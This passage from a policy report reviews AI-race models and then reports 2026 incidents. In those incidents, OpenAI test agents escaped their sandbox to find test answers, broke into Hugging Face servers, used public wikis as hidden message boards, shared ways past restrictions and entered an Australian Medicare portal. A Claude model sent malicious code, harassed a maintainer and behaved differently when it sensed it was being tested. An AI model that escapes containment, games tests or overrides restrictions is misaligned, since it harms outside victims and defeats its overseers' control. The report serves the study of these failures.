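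The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A "decisiveness" parameter, m, determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1 and 73% if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because being careful lowers a state's chance of winning more than it would if luck largely determined the outcome.

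In the model, openness has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are nearly level cut safety sharply to win. With the values in the main example, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. Publishing capabilities should therefore help if AI progress is hard to predict, but could do harm near the end of a race with a clear finish.

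Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases include the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the United States. American officials believed their country was behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper gives one case for each combination of secrecy or openness with a large or small gap, so the cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it.

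Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This suits AI better, because an agent can escape from a lab that finishes second. A state then has less to gain from its own precautions, because its rival's carelessness will account for part of the danger whatever it does. In the version of the model where nobody knows any state's capability, with enmity at 0.9, making the loser's safety matter as much as the winner's cuts the safety that states choose by 45%, provided they were below full safety to begin with. A state also takes fewer precautions when its rival minds disasters less. They assume that autocracies mind disasters less, based on research about military casualties, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

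In both models each side chooses its safety level once. Secrecy looks worse in models where rivals can watch and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep developing until they decide to stop for good. If the risk is high enough compared with the profits from going further, each wants to stop as long as the other does. When stopping is instantly visible, neither firm goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and follow. When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection can also backfire if the firms only partly trust each other, because each is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. Countries that want to help could therefore develop ways to verify what a lab is doing, which would make it easier for labs to hold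 back without making fast development any safer.

### When safer labs go faster

The main theoretical objection to safety aid is that a lab may respond to becoming safer by going faster. Suppose that the risk of an accident is hazard times speed, where hazard is the risk at a speed of 1. A lab starts with a hazard of 10% and a speed of 1, so its risk is 10%. Foreign experts then help it contain its agents, which lowers the hazard to 5%. If the lab keeps its speed at 1, its risk falls to 5%. If it speeds up to 2.2, its risk rises to 11%, and the donor is in more danger than before it gave the aid.

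The break-even speed is 2. In general, aid lowers the risk if speed rises by a smaller factor than the hazard falls. A lab might well exceed that limit if fear of an accident was the main thing holding it back. Imagine that it earns $340 million × v − $50 million × v² from a speed of v, and that an accident would cost it $2.4 billion. Its most profitable speed is then 3.4 − 24h, where h is the hazard, which gives these results:

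| Hazard | Speed the lab chooses | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 7% | 1.72 | 12.0% |
| 5% | 2.20 | 11.0% |
| 4% | 2.44 | 9.8% |
| 2% | 2.92 | 5.8% |

Modest aid makes things worse here, but aid that brings the hazard below about 4.2% makes them better. Speed has diminishing returns, so a lab already moving fast gains little from moving faster.

The objection has less force against a lab that ignores most of the damage it might do. Suppose an accident would cost the lab only $240 million because most of the harm falls on other people. Cutting the hazard from 10% to 5% then raises the lab's speed from 3.16 to just 3.28, and the risk falls from about 32% to 16%. The lab was barely slowing down for safety, so it has little reason to speed up when the hazard falls. The cross-border externality that makes aid desirable therefore also makes it less likely to backfire. Labs that already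 worry about accidents are the most likely to respond to aid by speeding up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same pattern in a richer model. Two states compete over a technology. Each state's knowledge of it is at level 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, from level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, so a state can benefit from waiting. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, and −1 for each side if there is a disaster, where e again measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

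In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20% each time a state uses it, the two states can settle into a cautious equilibrium in which neither uses the technology yet, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. Given the example's other figures, lowering the risk per use from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. The jump is abrupt partly because the model has only a few levels of power, and because the calculation assumes that states always find the safest available equilibrium.

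When enmity is high, states may already be using their most powerful technology. Making it safer then reduces the risk, because they cannot respond by becoming less cautious. It can therefore be safer to help a bitter rival improve its safety than to help a mild competitor, although helping the bitter rival is harder politically.

Stafford and colleagues also ask whether the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. It does if enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with its poorly understood technology, because it would otherwise gamble on that technology. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, catching up makes the race more dangerous. They warn outside powers against using this result to justify manipulating the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. They say researchers should sometimes hold back small safety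 advances until the work has progressed far enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that the type of help matters too. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady fraction of their top speed. A disaster can occur only while the leading firm is above the threshold. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level cannot sustain restraint. If the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, and in between either can happen. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, a lower hazard encourages haste. Faster progress in safety encourages pacing instead, because firms that pace themselves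 can then advance faster without taking risks.

Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 5% a year and the hazard above the threshold is constant. The firms are jointly better off pacing if the hazard exceeds 5% × (1 − g) a year. When g is 0.2, the cutoff is 4%, so aid that cuts the hazard from 5% to 2% makes racing the better option. If the aid also speeds up safety research until g is 0.8, the cutoff falls to 1% and pacing is better again. Each firm may still race because it expects the other to, and this equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

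Several conditions therefore favour aid:

- The aid reduces the hazard by a larger factor than the lab raises its speed. Large reductions are more likely to pass this test than small ones.
- Something else limits the lab's speed, such as a shortage of chips. In the first example, a lab that cannot go faster than 1.5 has a risk of 7.5% after the aid, however much it would like to hurry.
- Faster development does not make accidents much worse. If the aided lab speeds up to 1.8, its risk falls to 9%, but expected damage still rises if its more powerful systems would do 20% more harm.
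- Rivals do not speed up in response. If an unaided rival with a hazard of 10% goes from a speed of 1 to 1.2 while the aided lab goes to 1.8, the chance of at least one accident rises from 19% to almost 20%.

A donor can also ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it. This fits the finding in the economics of public goods that a donor does best to offer help in exchange for a binding commitment.

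### How much of the haste is due to rivalry?

If labs hurried only because other people bore the damage, liability or subsidies could correct the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of this externality from that of the desire to win. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff.

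In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when labs race and about 4% under the common rule. The contest's share of this difference depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% in a scenario that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. Correcting the externality alone would thus leave a large problem, as would more safety work alone. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline share, the chance of catastrophe in the race would still be about 54%.

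Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. If all labs published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could use the findings too.

More competitors can also shift resources from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds this effect when the same resources are divided among more firms. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they would expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off on average. Giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. This is a further reason for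 a donor to hesitate before giving a lab unrestricted money or computing power.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, better-paid unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent did, early momentum, fear of falling behind and their attitude to risk. This supports the idea that one developer's haste leads others to hurry. But the risk in the experiment fell on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how people behave when their choices endanger others.

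### From shared danger to deterrence

Some strategists start from the same danger but recommend threats instead of help. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state which loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority "jeopardizes the security of all states". Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry most about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people can supervise them. They think a state that runs this process as fast as possible with today's safeguards would probably lose control.

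A state might still take the risk. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the view that defeat was worse than nuclear war, and officials in an AI race could use similar reasoning to persuade themselves to accept a risk of 10% or more. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

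In the argument for deterrence, a state that loses control of its superintelligence endangers its rivals, while one that keeps control may be able to dominate them. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and data centres are hard to protect. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expects this will not try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers.

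They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. They reject a national project to monopolize superintelligence because it would invite attack. To maintain the standoff they propose instead, states would have to make clear what would provoke sabotage, put large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and accept enough inspection to show which facilities only run ordinary services.

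A country that feared only that its rival would carelessly lose control of its AI could offer the rival better containment tools instead of resorting to sabotage. Help is unattractive because the rival might instead keep control and dominate, and better containment makes that more likely. Deterrence is also poorly suited to smaller accidents. No country would bomb a data centre to prevent two days of lost hospital appointments, and most countries could not credibly threaten a superpower's labs.

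### Assumptions behind the numbers

Researchers assumed the numbers in these models rather than measuring them. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium, assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that only the order of the payoffs in its tables matters. That order is also disputed. Racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does only if the state prefers a dangerous race to holding back alone. The same paper argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits and make rivals more likely to race.

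Most models treat a country and its lab as one actor with one aim. In practice, companies lobby governments, and governments have to persuade voters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how advocates of an AI race argue that removing safety rules strengthens national security. Politicians may then relax the rules even if the rival is not close, and a change in the real gap between the labs might have little effect on their decision.

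Many of the models also include only two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few were near the frontier. But an agreement between two leaders would not bind the rest, and the least cautious developer might decide the outcome.

In most of these models, the first disaster ends the game, so nobody learns from it. Real labs have small accidents and carry on. Suppose the lab that stands to lose $2.4 billion believes its hazard is 5% when it is really 10%. It chooses a speed of 2.2 and runs a risk of 22%. If it learns the true hazard from a minor accident or a candid report from another lab, it slows to a speed of 1 and the risk falls to 10%. After a long run without accidents, it could wrongly lower its estimate of the hazard.

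## Incident reports: AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Nearly all of the 2026 accidents began in training, in testing or in a lab's internal use of its models, before any customer was involved. People inside and outside the labs have since learned much about where the failures spread, whom they affected and who noticed them.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public models and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models, according to its technical report on the incident. Starting on July 8, agents escaped that environment and reached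 the public internet. They were looking for the answers to their tests, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to 13, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Most attempts failed, but agents gained administrator-level control of a group of servers and copied four private code repositories. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that outside reviewers counted about 1,200 agents that shared an improvised message board, about 700 of which attacked Hugging Face.

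Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model powered them. It also informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned through this exchange that it was responsible for the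 intrusion. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to prevent this. In May, agents in training started using an internal service as a message board. Around May 26, a team saw them doing this and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, an alert led staff to a test run in which agents were probing the internal network, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over the internal service and shut the service down. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another at the time.

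No one was monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests either. According to Januschewsky, OpenAI estimated that such monitoring would have alerted its safety staff more than a day before the attack.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which apparently related to the tests. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It also advised all its users worldwide to replace their access tokens.

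Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. Open-weight models are one way risk crosses borders, but in this case one helped the victim of an accident at an American lab.

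OpenAI has called the incident a warning shot, according to Januschewsky. Axios had already used the phrase in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), which warned that hospitals, banks and utilities could be at greater risk as such systems spread.

Much of what outsiders know about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI. The company let in three reviewers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked on site for a total of six days and looked mainly at July 7 to 13. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that these terms made a truly independent inquiry impossible. The sequence of events at Hugging Face is better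 established, because Hugging Face had its own logs.

### DseWiki

While OpenAI's staff were dealing with the early warnings, other agents were filling the pages of DseWiki, a small German-language wiki for software developers that anyone could edit. Its operator is in Austria, although Reuters, which broke the story, described it as a German website and other outlets repeated this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, found that it belongs to a group of wikis run by Helmut Leitner of Graz. Leitner confirmed to the Austrian broadcaster ORF that the site is his.

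The agents had timed research tasks, such as looking up wages in American census data, and by the end some had as little as 13 seconds per answer. Later agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so a note left on a public page could save them the work. The agents also exchanged advice on getting past OpenAI's restrictions.

According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's agents started posting to DseWiki on May 24, and a moderator began cleaning up on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. Cornelißen reports that, at the peak, the moderator could delete around 100 pages a day by hand while 400 new ones appeared. Some agents detected the deletions and made backup copies.

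Published totals differ because they count different things. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, researchers identified roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. The data the researchers released for others to check contains 13,403 edits from DseWiki. Even this lowest figure is large for a wiki that had collected 2,640 pages in 25 years. Agents created about 4,600 pages across the affected wikis.

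The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* dates the discovery to late August, when the researchers found the pages, but the wiki's moderator had already seen them in June. The moderator had little way to trace them to a test in California. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name.

OpenAI may also have known in June. The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to the company. They inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Reuters' anonymous sources said officials had learned of the incident weeks before the article and kept it quiet. OpenAI has not said when it found out and denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

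The public learned of the incident on September 4, when Reuters and the researchers published their findings. OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards. Nolan reports that the company argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing unintended model behavior. Leitner ended open editing on the same day, and contributors now must ask him for a password.

On September 7 the European Commission said it was "looking into" the case and had received an incident report from OpenAI (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle: *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, 2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, added that there had been "many losses of control recently". The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadlines in the EU's AI Act. Austria and Germany are both in the EU, so the confusion about the site's location did not affect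 the Commission's role.

Within hours of the first report, volunteers began to find other sites that agents had reached, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On September 9, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Agents had also used other people's exposed access keys to collect public crime figures from an FBI site.

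A day later, *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) put the count at more than 20. Reuters reviewed the findings of six researchers and groups and judged that the behaviour was not hacking and was in some ways "closer to spam". Most of the named sites are American.

In an article that Euronext carried, OpenAI told Reuters that it had so far found no other incident that matched the one at Hugging Face in severity or scale. By then, OpenAI had known for more than three weeks about an intrusion into a foreign government's systems.

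### An Australian government portal

On June 18 an OpenAI research model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the model reached four Australian government systems in all. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face incident. On September 10 it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal.

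OpenAI told the agency about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. The company did not know about it for roughly the first eight weeks, then waited almost four more. It says it wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The Australian side was also slow. Staff read the email on September 11, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Emails and texts released later also show delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Faster notification by labs will therefore achieve less if the recipient has nobody ready to deal with it. Safety capacity-building could fill this gap at modest cost.

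*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

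The Australian case most resembles the invented hospital-bookings example, and it is a stronger example of cross-border harm than DseWiki. The agents at DseWiki abused a site that was open to public contributions, whereas the model in Australia entered a restricted part of a government's systems, and the government did not find out until the lab told it.

### Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the California-based non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation on October 5. It found that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis without the approval that its volunteer communities require for bots (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Nearly all the edits were in test areas ordinary readers never see. The foundation considered a few edits potentially malicious because they would have misused a citation tool. Other agents tried and failed to compromise a note-taking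 service. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The larger burden was traffic. The agents sent millions of automated requests, along with hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, the database of facts behind many Wikipedia pages. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage on May 13. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

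The evidence linking the agents to the outage is weak. Januschewsky notes that OpenAI is analysing the activity with the foundation but has not confirmed that the agents were its own, and that the investigation could not verify that they played a part in the outage. Bots already accounted for 65% of the foundation's most resource-intensive traffic in 2025, so it is hard to isolate one company's share. The burden on the foundation is better established. Its staff and volunteers had to trace the activity and undo the edits, and donors pay for its servers.

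### Accidents during safety tests

The agents in all these cases came from OpenAI, but an accident also happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models to help make AI safer. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American lab Anthropic, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm had resulted.

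It then replayed the scenario to see why the model had behaved this way. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which is evidence against the explanation that it took the target for part of the exercise. The model kept attacking even though it often said, when asked separately, that doing so would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

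The accident complicates the case for helping more countries to test AI models. A test on the live internet can expose a danger before a model's release, but it also puts outsiders at risk. Suppose an institute learns something worth $1 million to the world from such a test, which has a 2% chance of doing $10 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $0.2 million, so the test is worth running. If the chance is 20%, the expected damage is $2 million and the institute should not run it. An institute that counts only what it learns would run the test in both cases. Testers can therefore create the same externality as labs, and a country that receives help with testing also needs help with containment.

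Anthropic has also had accidents in its own work. On October 9, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

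In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026). Januschewsky, citing the New York Times, notes that Meta has also reported smaller incidents.

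### How much of this crossed a border?

| Incident | Who was affected | Did it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A company with headquarters in New York, a large Paris office and users worldwide | Uncertain: the company's disclosure does not locate the servers, though users abroad had to take precautions |
| DseWiki | A volunteer-run site in Graz | Yes, from the United States to Austria |
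| Other sites in September | Mainly American institutions among those named | Mostly no |
| Medicare portal | The Australian government | Yes, from the United States to Australia |
| Wikimedia | A foundation in California, possibly also users of its data elsewhere | No for the foundation; unproven for the users |
| UK AI Security Institute test | The maintainer of a software project | The model was American and the test British; the maintainer's country is not public |
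| Anthropic's own report | Websites that included US government agencies and the Philadelphia police | No for those named |

Two cases clearly support the premise that accidents reach people in other countries. An Austrian volunteer and an Australian agency had to deal with the results of tests in which they had no part. The agents were looking for statistics or a place to leave notes, and they could reach a server abroad as easily as one at home.

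But most of the known victims are in the same country as the lab. This weakens the argument somewhat, because a country has more reason to take care when more of the damage falls at home. If the 2026 incidents are typical, the American government has strong reasons of its own to make its labs more careful. The incidents may not be typical, though, because many of the agents' tasks involved American statistics, which led them to American sites. Agents with other tasks would have gone elsewhere.

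The list of victims is also incomplete. Researchers could find the agents on wikis because a wiki keeps a public record of every edit. A private company's server has no such public record, and its owner may never notice a brief intrusion. The Australian case came to light only because OpenAI went back through its old test runs. No one can calculate an accident rate from the known incidents without knowing how many runs the labs carried out and how many of those they have since checked.

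### Why the damage stayed small

On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, each of these events would be a Deviation, far below the $1 billion threshold. The damage was small largely because the agents were working to pass tests, and most did only what helped them pass. They were capable of worse, since agents that can take administrator-level control of servers at a technology company with professional security staff could presumably also disrupt a badly defended hospital. The small damage so far is therefore weak evidence about what agents might do if they had a different task or a criminal directed them.

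The lowered safeguards are a better reason to read the evidence cautiously. OpenAI and the UK institute had both switched off protections on purpose, so neither incident shows how the same model would behave for an ordinary customer. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This caution does not apply to every case, since the agents on DseWiki were doing web research with permission to read the internet, and some of Anthropic's incidents happened during internal use. Safeguards that a lab applies only at release also do little to protect foreign countries from accidents that happen earlier. Even if Australia had banned OpenAI's products, the research model could still have entered the Australian portal.

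In the reported cases, people could stop the agents once they knew about them. OpenAI halted the hacking tests soon after the alert of July 19, and by July 25 it had ended all training and use of the research model. It had missed one version from the same model family, which it found and shut down on July 29. In controlled tests, some models have completed steps needed to copy themselves to other machines when security was simple, but these tests do not show that a copy could survive a determined effort to remove it. Ordinary shutdown would be much less effective against agents that could do this reliably. The problem so far has been that labs did not notice for weeks what their agents were doing, and being able to shut agents down does not protect anyone during that time.

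The incidents also bear on the dispute between the UN panel and Tucker and colleagues about whether carelessness or training methods are to blame. The ignored alerts and missing monitoring at OpenAI point to carelessness. But agents from a second lab also got past restrictions, and one of them did so while a specialist government institute was using it. OpenAI names both training incentives and missing safeguards as causes. It had rewarded its research model for persistence, which is useful in an agent but becomes dangerous when the only remaining way to finish a task is forbidden.

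Whichever cause matters more, simple precautions would have helped in these cases. Monitoring would have given OpenAI a day's warning, and an agent without internet access cannot file a false police tip. Other labs can adopt both measures without new research. But monitoring takes staff and computing power, and a lab that tests its agents offline learns less about how they will behave on the live web.

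## Comparisons of safety practice between labs and countries

The incident reports of 2026 don't reliably show which labs are careful, because a lab that never checks its old test runs has nothing to report. Someone has to apply the same measure to several labs to find out how much their practices differ and whether the differences follow national lines. So far, outsiders have graded what labs publish, and governments have tested how models respond to dangerous requests. Labs have only occasionally shown outside reviewers their confidential evidence.

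### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded nine companies in six areas. They used absolute standards, so every company could have done well, and they chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average across the areas, with an A worth 4 points, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

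| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
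| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A safety framework is a lab's published rules for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Existential safety covers a lab's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

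If Google DeepMind counts as American because of its owner, the five American companies have an average score of 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. But Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, so the spread within the United States is almost twice the gap between the two countries. Meta and xAI average 0.99, so the other three American companies account for most of the American lead. xAI also scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The French company Mistral scores lowest, although the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety.

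The national gap also varies widely by area. Converted back into points, the letter grades for risk assessment average about 1.8 for the American companies and zero for the Chinese ones, while those for current harms average about 1.5 and 1.4. The current harms area covers results on safety benchmarks, resistance to tampering and the record of real incidents, including the sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The Chinese labs therefore look much worse on documented procedures than on how their products behave. This may be partly because fewer of their incidents become public. Reviewers did know of one at Alibaba Cloud, where an agent acted without permission, and credited the company with handling it properly.

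Because the evidence is mostly public, the reviewers often could not tell whether a lab did little about safety or just published little about it. They could not verify companies' claims or judge how well a lab protects its weights from theft, which companies rarely disclose. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, which counted against them directly and left the reviewers less evidence to grade. Answering did not guarantee a good result, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

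One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company that hopes to build superintelligence loses credit on this indicator for disagreeing about policy, whatever precautions it takes. Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, have written or campaigned on the international risks of AI. The panel does include a prominent Chinese researcher, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, and the institute gave all reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western disclosure habits.

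### Weaknesses at the top-graded labs

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and singled out OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Seven weeks later the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of its tests. The grade fairly reflected what OpenAI had published, but readers of those documents could not have known that staff had already noticed agents in training reaching the internet. The reviewers found one relevant clue in OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing of its models finished only after "some period of broad internal use". Nearly all the accidents of 2026 began in that period.

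Published policies can also change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

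Mengesha's broader criticism is that labs' policies focus on preventing failures and contain little about whom to call and how to respond together when prevention fails. This matches what happened in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence and took days to connect it.

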